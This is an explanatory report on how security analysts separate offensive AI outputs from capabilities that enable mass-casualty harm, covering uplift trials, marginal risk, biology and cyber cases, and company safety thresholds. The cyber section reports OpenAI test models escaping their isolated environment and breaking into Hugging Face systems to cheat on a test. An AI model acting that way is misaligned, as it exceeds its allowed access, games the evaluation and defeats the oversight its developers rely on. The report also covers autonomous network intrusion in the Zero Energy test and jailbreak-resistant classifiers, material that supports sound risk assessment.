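# How National Security Analysts Tell Harmful AI Outputs from Truly Dangerous AI Capabilities

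## Harmful outputs, dangerous capabilities and threat assessment

National security analysts, who work in intelligence services, ministries, research institutes and artificial intelligence (AI) companies, try to distinguish AI systems' harmful outputs from their much rarer dangerous capabilities. A *harmful output* is something an AI system says or makes that hurts, offends or misleads people without making mass-casualty harm materially easier to cause. *Mass-casualty harm* means many deaths or serious injuries from one event, though laws and companies set the number differently. A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that makes such harm materially easier for some actor to cause. The standard example is the ability to help a person with no specialist training make a biological weapon.

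In practice, harmful outputs are fairly easy to confuse with dangerous capabilities, because the outputs that sound worst often would not help an attacker.

### Four cases

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on X, posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Days earlier, xAI had changed Grok's standing instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI took Grok offline for a while. It later apologised and blamed an update that had left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

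Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in 2025 at age 24. Her mother sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June 2026. She alleges that Alice told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, that it validated those thoughts and disparaged crisis hotlines, and that OpenAI's safety systems never flagged the conversations for human review. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT Alice used is no longer available. The family's lawyers count 18 similar suits in California, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026).

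On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT to ask about explosives, fireworks and how to buy a phone anonymously. The sheriff called this a "game changer", and OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot just before the blast, which left seven people with minor injuries and the hotel almost undamaged, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). The FBI has since reported that suspects in the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, also used an AI chat program, according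 to news reports in the AI Incident Database.

In the remaining case, which no known attack matches, someone without training tries to grow a dangerous virus, fails, describes the failure to a chatbot and learns what went wrong. Researchers have tested parts of this scenario. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus. (An LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind a chatbot.) Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is no real difference, though the AI group tended to get further through the tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based biology problems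 that are *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Both teams used models from 2025, which are well behind today's. The AI company Anthropic reported possible biological misuse in September 2026, but it involved scientists rather than untrained people, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

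### How bad an output is, and what it enables

Analysts can judge any of these outputs by how bad it is, including how cruel or false it is and how much it hurts the reader. They can also judge it by what it enables someone to do that was not possible for that person before. The two judgments are almost completely unrelated.

Grok's posts were about as vile as a chatbot's words get, but they gave nobody a means of killing anyone. If the Carrier allegations are true, the result was a death, which is far worse than any insult, but a conversation of that kind endangers the person having it and does not equip anyone to kill a crowd. Most of the Las Vegas questions were bland. One was whether fireworks are legal in Arizona, which a family planning a holiday might ask. The laboratory advice would look the most innocent of all. Supervisors give students the same sort of help every week, and a filter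 that catches hatred or gore would let it through.

Analysts can also mistake a harmful output for a dangerous capability. A chatbot's confident but wrong recipe for a nerve agent would make headlines but wouldn't help anyone make the weapon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that seeing a model produce harmful outputs is not enough to measure how much it helps an attacker. Their team comes from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. *CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the traditional classes of weapon of mass destruction.

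Conventional explosives can cause mass casualties (the Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168 people in 1995), so the lack of a pathogen is not enough to class the Las Vegas attack as a "harmful output". A better reason is that ChatGPT seems to have added little to what a trained soldier could do with a search engine. OpenAI has an interest in that interpretation, though, and the sheriff's remark suggests the opposite. Neither OpenAI nor the sheriff compared the attack with the one Livelsberger would have planned without AI.

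### Intent, capability and opportunity

Since long before chatbots, security services have sorted threats by asking whether an actor wants to do harm (intent), has the means and skill to do it (capability), and has a chance to act (opportunity). *Terrorism Net Assessment*, from the American research institute RAND, uses nearly the same criteria, with access to targets in place of opportunity. Canada considers intent, capability and opportunity when it sets its terrorism threat level. According to the Government of Canada's *Questions and Answers on Canada's National Terrorism Threat Levels*, a move to one of the top levels would mean that a person or group had increased either intent or capability. A rise in capability alone can therefore raise the threat level, even without a new group or grievance.

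Threat assessments do not measure offensive speech. When New Zealand lowered its threat level from medium to low, Rebecca Kitteridge, then head of its Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), said the level "does not reflect levels of hate speech or violent rhetoric". Kitteridge explains in NZSIS's *National Terrorism Threat Level revised from MEDIUM to LOW* that the level is meant to inform officials how likely an attack is. By that standard, Grok's posts would matter only if they made someone want to attack.

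An AI system could affect all three elements, though not equally. The Carrier suit alleges that the chatbot affected intent by strengthening a wish to die. Tests of dangerous capability do not usually examine the separate question of whether a chatbot could strengthen a wish to kill many people. Gupta and colleagues, for example, give each participant a fictional attacker whose motives are already specified.

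Most of the worry concerns capability, since chatbots are good at explaining, planning and finding errors. Their effect on opportunity is mixed. A chatbot cannot provide a laboratory or a controlled material, but it can suggest how to avoid notice, which is the kind of help Livelsberger sought when he asked about phones. Unlike a library book, a chatbot can also reduce opportunity. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk to others.

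RAND's analysts observe that large, concentrated groups have tended to have both the intent and the capability for very harmful attacks. Scattered individuals and small cells may have better access to targets because they are widely spread, but less capability and commitment. This helps explain why capability gets so much attention, since the fear is that AI could give such individuals the capability they have lacked.

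### Severity and likelihood

Intent, capability and opportunity mainly affect how likely an attack is. Analysts judge its potential harm separately. An early version of the UK government's *National Security Risk Assessment* plotted dangers by likelihood and impact, and gave the most weight to those that scored high on both. Weapons of mass destruction are hard to rank this way. In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the US Department of Homeland Security's office for countering them, described any such threat as "low probability, but high impact".

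A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, the same as a hazard that kills 100 people every year. If an AI system doubles the chance of the attack, the expected toll rises to 200 deaths a year, but the probability of a year without an attack falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Anyone waiting for incidents would almost certainly see none that year in either case. Researchers can count recorded slurs, but they have to assess the risk of mass-casualty harm from tests and from the steps an attacker would need to take, which leaves far more room for disagreement.

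AI may increase both the likelihood and the severity of an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a June 2025 roundtable in Washington thought general-purpose chatbots could lower barriers for a wide range of people, while specialised biological design tools could raise the ceiling on what skilled actors can attempt. Lower barriers could make an attack more likely by increasing the number of potential attackers, and a higher ceiling could make an attack more severe.

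The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ranks severity by whether governments can cope. Its report *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) defines a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state. *Catalyzing Crisis* argues that debate swings between present-day harms, such as bias and discrimination, and the possibility of human extinction, and overlooks the catastrophes in between. Most of the national security argument about AI concerns these intermediate catastrophes.

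### Measuring what AI adds

Analysts use *uplift* to measure how much an AI system adds to an attacker's capability. Uplift is the improvement the system gives a person at a task over the *baseline*, which is what the same person could do without it, usually with the internet and older tools. If 10 in 100 people manage a task with a search engine, and 15 in 100 manage it when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. An *uplift trial* measures this by comparing people who have the AI system with similar people who do not.

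Keeping AI out of the baseline takes some work. Hong and colleagues let their comparison group use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube but blocked AI models on the devices and the network. Zhang and colleagues had theirs avoid the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. An internet without AI is an increasingly artificial baseline. A trial that uses it measures what AI in general adds, which may be much more than the latest model adds over earlier ones.

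A *non-expert*, or *novice*, is a person without specialist training in the field, but researchers draw the boundary in different places. For biology, Gupta and colleagues require at least one college-level course in a relevant life science and exclude anyone with a degree in the field. They set no minimum for nuclear weapons. About four in five of Hong and colleagues' participants were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Zhang and colleagues recruited 10 people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy and 47 with technical training who could program. A finding about "novices" may therefore concern a philosopher or a biology student, even though the biology student has much less to learn.

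A *pathway to harm* is the sequence of steps an actor must complete to cause a given harm, from intention to effect. In Gupta and colleagues' version for chemical and biological weapons, the attacker chooses an agent and a target, obtains resources, produces the agent, turns it into a weapon and releases it, while avoiding injury and defences. The *bottleneck* is the step that most often stops an actor. It matters because the chances of completing independent steps multiply. If an actor would complete each of three steps 90% of the time and a fourth only 2% of the time, the chance of completing all four is about 1.5%. An AI system that made the three easy steps certain would raise that chance only to 2%, while one that raised the hard step from 2% to 10% would raise it to about 7%.

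Analysts care less about how much information an AI system can provide than about which step it helps with. According to Callahan, "the physical creation of these threats remains hard." This is partly because it requires *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. A chatbot that recites a textbook doesn't supply that skill, but one that can look at a failed experiment and suggest the cause comes closer to replacing the experienced colleague a lone attacker lacks.

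### Why biology is the central example

The four classes of CBRN weapons raise different problems. Chemical weapons poison their victims, and biological weapons use living organisms or the toxins they produce. Radiological weapons expose people to radiation or contaminate a place without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release energy from fission or fusion.

Biology stands out partly because so much of its knowledge is dual-use. Understanding how a virus infects cells helps vaccine research and could also help someone make a weapon. Much of that knowledge is public and sought for good reasons, and a developer could not remove it all from a model without making the model worse at medicine. Small quantities can also matter, because living agents multiply. The Federation of American Scientists cites a team that re-created horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2017 for an estimated $100,000,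 which is closer to a laboratory's budget than a national weapons programme's. Some agents, though by no means all, spread from person to person. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) warns that once pandemics or similar harms have begun, "there may be limited opportunity to stop them", and that they could affect everyone alive.

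Chemistry shares the first of these features but not the others. A poison does not reproduce, so the number of victims depends on how much of it reaches people, and a large attack needs a large supply. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is getting fissile material, which is scarce, expensive to make and guarded. The basic physics has been public for decades, and a clearer explanation of it would not provide the material.

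There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the biological example. Callahan's office concentrated on chemical and biological threats partly because AI-assisted work in those fields was further along, but also because the Department of Energy was writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats. When Gupta and colleagues tested attack planning in all four classes, they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A contagious weapon also suits few military purposes because nobody can control it. According to a background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' report, states still find large-scale biological weapons of limited use for this reason, and most attempts by non-state groups failed because the work was too complex. Biology is central because of how severe an attack could be, but analysts disagree about how likely one is and how far AI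 changes that likelihood.

### Four views of where the line belongs

Some analysts judge an AI output's danger by how much closer it brings someone to causing mass casualties than other tools would. Others want developers to treat a model as dangerous until they have ruled the danger out, an idea that shapes several AI companies' safety thresholds. Sceptics maintain that skill, materials and intent remain the real barriers, and that better information does little to lower them. Critics of the distinction between harmful outputs and dangerous capabilities say that, by starting at mass casualties, it leaves out too much of the serious harm AI can do.

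## The view that danger is what AI adds to a path to mass casualties

Some analysts call an AI capability dangerous only if a particular kind of actor gets materially closer to mass-casualty harm with the system than without it. By the same test, a virology textbook full of facts about dangerous viruses would not count as dangerous. Taking it away would leave an attacker about as far from a weapon as before, because the same facts are in other books and on the internet.

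The best argument for this view is that simpler tests would classify too much as dangerous. If knowing about pathogens makes a model dangerous, it makes libraries and medical schools dangerous too. Anyone who calls a model dangerous because it beats experts in a biology exam still has to explain how its answers would help an attacker. Comparing what an actor can do with and without the model avoids both problems. It also shows analysts which step AI has made easier, and therefore which step to protect. People who disagree about a model can at least identify which actor, harm or step they disagree about.

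### Marginal risk

Researchers call this added danger *marginal risk*. Much of the thinking behind it comes from a dispute over *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer can no longer restrict or withdraw them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as how much these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, says an earlier policy brief had urged people to consider marginal risk.

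The team found an example in biology of why the baseline matters. One group of researchers had found that an open model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Another group pointed out that the same information was on the public internet. Both were right, and without an agreed baseline they could have kept disagreeing indefinitely.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, and describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences against it. The analyst then gives evidence of what the models add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The team checked seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete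 in six. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong.

The team also worked through two cases. It judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, which attackers could already run with older tools. It judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and developers could not recall the models. So a model can add a great deal to a serious harm without making mass casualties more likely. Marginal risk separates harmful outputs from dangerous capabilities only if the analyst has already chosen mass casualties as the harm to measure, and the method does not justify that choice.

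The US government adopted the idea in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidelines apply only to the additional or novel misuse risk a model introduces. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists a greater emphasis on this marginal risk among the main changes from the July 2024 draft. The current version is still a second draft. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists nothing after the public consultation closed on 15 March 2025 in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

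Under the draft, a developer writes a profile of each threat, covering the actor, the chain of tasks, the model's relevance to each task and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and counts existing AI models among the tools the actor already has. For chemical and biological threats, the draft distinguishes states from three kinds of non-state actor: organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors or small groups with little expertise.

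It also divides the barriers they face into technical, operational and motivational ones. The motivational barriers are easy to overlook. A model could lead someone to try who otherwise would not have, by making a complicated project look manageable or removing the need to recruit a collaborator.

### Ladders and gates

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* illustrates the comparison with a ladder leading to a gate. Carter Musheno wrote the article in August 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, including expertise, money, materials, access and helpers. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, a state with most of them and a novice with few. AI can add rungs by explaining, planning,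 writing code and finding faults, but it cannot supply physical materials such as uranium.

The height of a gate represents difficulty, not how bad the outcome would be. The most worrying combination is a terrible outcome behind a low gate, while a high gate would offer some comfort.

A single missing item can block a real pathway to mass casualties. Someone who has no virus to work with, for example, can't make up for that with more information. The ladder comparison is misleading in this respect, because it suggests that enough rungs of any kind will get a person to the top.

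CSIS lists six things that a test of dangerous capabilities should establish. Put as questions, they are:

1. What is the harmful outcome, and how much harm counts? "Helps with biology" is too vague to test.
2. Who is the actor, and what can that actor already do?
3. Which bottleneck does the model remove or weaken?
4. How much does the model change the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the attempt, or the expertise it requires?
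5. Which physical constraints remain, and at which points do people still have to act?
6. Could the same capability also strengthen the defence?

CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. It calls the capability significantly dangerous when the change lets new kinds of people cause the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide.

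Unlike the others, the question about defenders matters mainly for deciding what to do about a dangerous capability, such as whether to withhold it or give it to defenders early. It matters much less for judging whether the capability is dangerous, because helping a vaccine laboratory does not make a capability any less useful to an attacker.

### The same answer for three actors

Suppose someone who wants to cause an outbreak that kills thousands tells a chatbot that a virus will not grow in the laboratory. The chatbot gives a sensible general answer that lists the usual reasons such work fails and explains how to tell them apart. The intended outbreak and the chatbot's answer stay the same from case to case, and only the person asking changes.

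A novice has the most to gain from help diagnosing a failed experiment, because beginners lack the expertise to do it themselves. But a novice may describe the problem wrongly or be unable to carry out the suggested checks. More failures will follow, and the novice still needs a dangerous virus, equipment, and ways to produce enough of the virus and release it. One answer therefore makes almost no difference, but months of good answers, one after each failure, would be much more serious and could change who is able to do the work.

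A trained virologist already has a laboratory and can act on the advice the same day. This person would probably have found the answer anyway, in the literature or by asking a colleague, so the advice mainly saves time. Using a chatbot may also help conceal the work, since a colleague might wonder why anyone was working on that virus. The advice helps more if the virologist is working outside their specialty.

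A state laboratory employs people who can answer the question themselves, so a model's answer might save them only an afternoon. Politics or the limited military use of such a weapon is more likely to hold a state back. The NIST draft similarly argues that access to a model matters less in professional laboratories because success there is already likely.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the differences. It assumes that each actor gets AI help throughout the laboratory work and with nothing else.

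| Actor | Chance of completing the laboratory work, without AI and with it | Chance of completing every other step | Chance of completing the whole path, without AI and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1%, rising to 3% | 2% | 0.02%, rising to 0.06% |
| Trained virologist | 40%, rising to 50% | 10% | 4%, rising to 5% |
| State laboratory | 95%, unchanged | 80% | 76%, unchanged |

AI triples the novice's chance of success and raises the virologist's by a quarter, but the virologist's gain is one percentage point, 25 times the novice's. The novice is therefore the bigger worry if analysts measure AI's effect as a ratio, and the virologist is if they measure it in percentage points. The state laboratory is by far the most capable of the three, but AI adds nothing to the danger it poses.

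A different capability could change the ranking. CSIS describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project required expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Such a tool would be useless to a novice but could give a well-equipped laboratory a new ability.

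### Cyber, biology and nuclear weapons

The method's results vary by field mainly because attackers in different fields still lack different things after AI has given all the help it can. An individual who wants a nuclear weapon would still lack nearly everything needed to build one, including enriched uranium, precision manufacturing, specialised facilities and the backing of a state.

In a 2025 paper summarised by CSIS, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could lower the knowledge barriers to nuclear weapons for countries that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. It might also help them hide the work. Only actors with substantial resources gain anything in this case, unlike in the virus example, where the actor with the most resources gained nothing.

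Biology is in between because the materials are less scarce than for nuclear weapons, so advice is more useful, but somebody still has to do the physical work. Trials have so far found clearer gains from AI in written and computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. Some of the other barriers, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, exist only because people maintain them. CSIS notes that the US government has not finished an updated screening framework that was due in August 2025. If screening lapsed, the same AI model would become more dangerous.

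In cyber, the whole operation can take place on computers. Training also tends to improve cyber skills quickly, because checking whether code works is easy to automate. A model can therefore carry out most of an attack by itself, and sometimes the model is the attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. An analyst who considered only novices, experts and states would have missed this case, because there was no human attacker.

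Defenders can benefit quickly in cyber as well. CSIS reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

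The newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its test networks.

Zero Energy's test is much closer to real misuse than any responsible test of biological weapons can be. The NIST draft sorts tests by how closely they resemble misuse. Close matches, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system, come first. Safe proxies, such as making a harmless virus with properties similar to those of a dangerous one, come next. Zero Energy's test is nearly a close match, because breaking into a simulated network takes much the same actions as breaking into a real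 one. A biologist who has seen a novice grow a harmless virus still has to argue that the result would apply to a dangerous one.

The test differed from a real attack in important ways, though. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public can do with them. No security team was watching and responding, and the network was smaller than most companies'. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes these limits and reports that the institute considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

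Another company, Irregular, tested the models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17%, but that neither solved any in the most difficult class.

In terms of marginal risk, the Zero Energy result is strong evidence of ability but weaker evidence of uplift. It shows a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions, although that model might have done better with more time or different instructions. We also don't know from this result how a human team would have done on the same network. Some news coverage contrasted the five hours of the fastest run with the five months the institute spent on Zero Energy, but Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to break into a network with the time taken to build one.

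A break-in is also not a mass-casualty event. Zero Energy imitates a commercial research company, where an intruder could steal secrets. To kill large numbers of people, an attacker would have to reach computers that control something physical, such as a chemical plant or a water supply, and cause a failure that the operators could not stop in time. The test came close to one harm, the compromise of a network, but did not measure the rest of the path to mass casualties.

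### Rising baselines, small gains and more attackers

Critics of marginal risk worry that the baseline will keep rising. If it includes existing models, as it does in the NIST draft, a new model can look acceptable as long as it adds only a little risk beyond the last one. Suppose each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by a quarter over the previous model. Each increase would look modest, but together they would make the novice more than nine times as likely to succeed.

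Baselines can rise quickly as open-weight models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute cautions that this finding does not predict whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps of 2026. If they do, a developer could truthfully say that many cyber skills were already available in models anyone could download.

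Defenders of the method can reply that it allows more than one baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues expected analysts to use several, including hypothetical ones. A government planning its defences needs a comparison with an internet without AI, which measures everything AI has added. A comparison with the tools available today shows whether holding back one more model would make a difference. The ninefold rise would be obvious in the first comparison but nearly invisible in the second, so an analyst who reports only the second gives an incomplete answer.

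This reply is convincing in principle, but it depends on evaluators making the comparison. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still do not systematically measure open-weight models against such baselines. It also warns that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm a model will do later, because users can modify the model and remove its safeguards. It recommends defining in advance what should trigger a new comparison.

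Small gains can also compound along a single pathway. If an attacker has to complete six independent steps and has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all six is about 1.6%. Raising the chance at each step to 60% increases the overall chance to about 4.7%, roughly three times as high. An evaluator who tested the steps separately might dismiss each gain as minor.

Testing the whole pathway at once, as the institute did with its simulated network, would address this problem. In biology, however, this is expensive, and nobody can safely run the full sequence with a dangerous agent. Testing single steps is more useful for reassurance. If a model can't help with a step that every attacker must complete, it probably can't enable a novice to complete the whole path, however well it does on the other steps.

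Judging one actor at a time can also be misleading. In the table above, one virologist gains as much as 25 novices. If would-be attackers include more than 25 novices for every virologist, most of the added danger comes from novices, even though each is still very unlikely to succeed. AI might also increase the number of people who try. An uplift trial cannot detect that, because the researchers recruit the participants and give them the task. In cyber, the number of people matters less, since one person can run many copies of a model. A hundred attempts at the median Zero Energy price would cost about $17,000.

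The NIST draft has developers consider how many malicious actors there are and whether a model would add to them, and CSIS treats an increase in the number of people who can cause a harm as a sign of significant danger. But an AI company has little idea how many people want to start an epidemic. Intelligence agencies know more, although much of what they know is secret and some of it is guesswork. So although the method calls for the number of attackers, public analyses usually have to omit it or assume a figure.

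Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework covers only risks that someone has already thought of, a limitation that better baselines and longer tests would not remove. Even for familiar risks, the evidence is often missing. The six incomplete studies they examined did not show whether open models had increased the danger. An analyst can answer "unknown" in such a case, but a company with a finished model still has to decide whether to release it.

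## The view that a model is dangerous until danger is ruled out

On the precautionary view, that company should apply the safeguards suited to a dangerous model until it has good evidence that the model is not dangerous. *Safeguards* are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as filters on a model's answers, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft. Drug regulators follow a similar rule, requiring a manufacturer to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it.

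The default is attractive for biological weapons because the harm could be enormous and perhaps irreversible, and the tests that might reveal it are poor. People who hold this view can accept marginal risk as the definition of danger. They disagree with others who use that definition about who has to prove what, and about what should happen until the question is settled.

### Ruling in and ruling out

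A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, defined in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards or other action. *Ruling in* means showing with enough confidence that a model has reached the threshold, and *ruling out* means showing with enough confidence that it has not. Many models have been neither ruled in nor ruled out. A company that waits to rule the capability in will leave those models with ordinary protections, while a precautionary company will give them the stronger safeguards.

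Either policy will sometimes be wrong. If a company clears a dangerous model, the result could be an epidemic. If it puts safeguards on a harmless one, biologists get refusals to reasonable questions, the company pays for filters and vetting, and some customers leave. These harms are much more likely than an epidemic, but they are smaller and easier to reverse.

Suppose, for illustration, that strong safeguards would cost $100 million, including lost research, and would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. They are then worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A policy of waiting for 90% confidence would leave the model without them at every probability from 1% to 90%.

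One test will rarely move an analyst's estimate out of that range. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and runs a test that catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A clean result lowers the chance to about 8%, and a bad result raises it to about 64%. Either way, the precautionary company would add safeguards and the company waiting for 90% would not.

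By the same arithmetic, if the harm is $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the safeguards become worthwhile at a chance of 1 in 100,000, and no test of a language model could rule out danger to that standard. Taken literally, the argument would justify almost any restriction on almost any model, provided someone could imagine a bad enough outcome. One purpose of thresholds is to prevent this by limiting the analysis to a few dangers that experts consider credible.

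Early chatbots were easy to rule out as dangerous because they failed easy tests. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses won't guide anyone through months of laboratory work. Passing the same test is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) called the result a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0 of its safety policy. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

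### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required stronger protections for a model that had reached a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the policy also followed the precautionary view by requiring them when the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below a threshold.

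The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below it. Opus 4 did clearly better on tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states explicitly that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the new protections, but could not rule out the need. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller advance, did not come close to the threshold.

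Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that if the company was unsure whether it could rule out helping a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, "we want to bias towards caution", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

The central part of ASL-3 was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that read questions and answers as they pass and block a small class of harmful ones. At first these covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was mainly worried about *universal jailbreaks*, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections and would let someone extract help over weeks of work. It was not trying to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. It also listed more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights, including a limit on how fast data could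 leave its systems. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the filters, and Anthropic reserved the right to drop the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July when it released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

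Neither decision was a finding that a model could help a novice build a weapon. Readers can easily miss this when a headline says that a company "activated" protections or gave its own product a "High" rating. For an analyst, both decisions are evidence that the companies had lost confidence in their reasons for ruling out the danger. This evidence is useful but much weaker than evidence of uplift.

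### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, and if the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background. Unlike the 2025 threshold, CB-1 does not cover radiological or nuclear weapons.

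CB-2 concerns a much more capable attacker. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. That means a well-resourced team could, with the model's help, design an agent, check that it works, prepare it for use and spread it, all without recruiting one of the few specialists it would otherwise need.

The footnotes contain most of the precise definitions. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading international programmes. "Few" specialists means roughly hundreds worldwide. The comparison is with a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. The weapons that count are those that could cause an event with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

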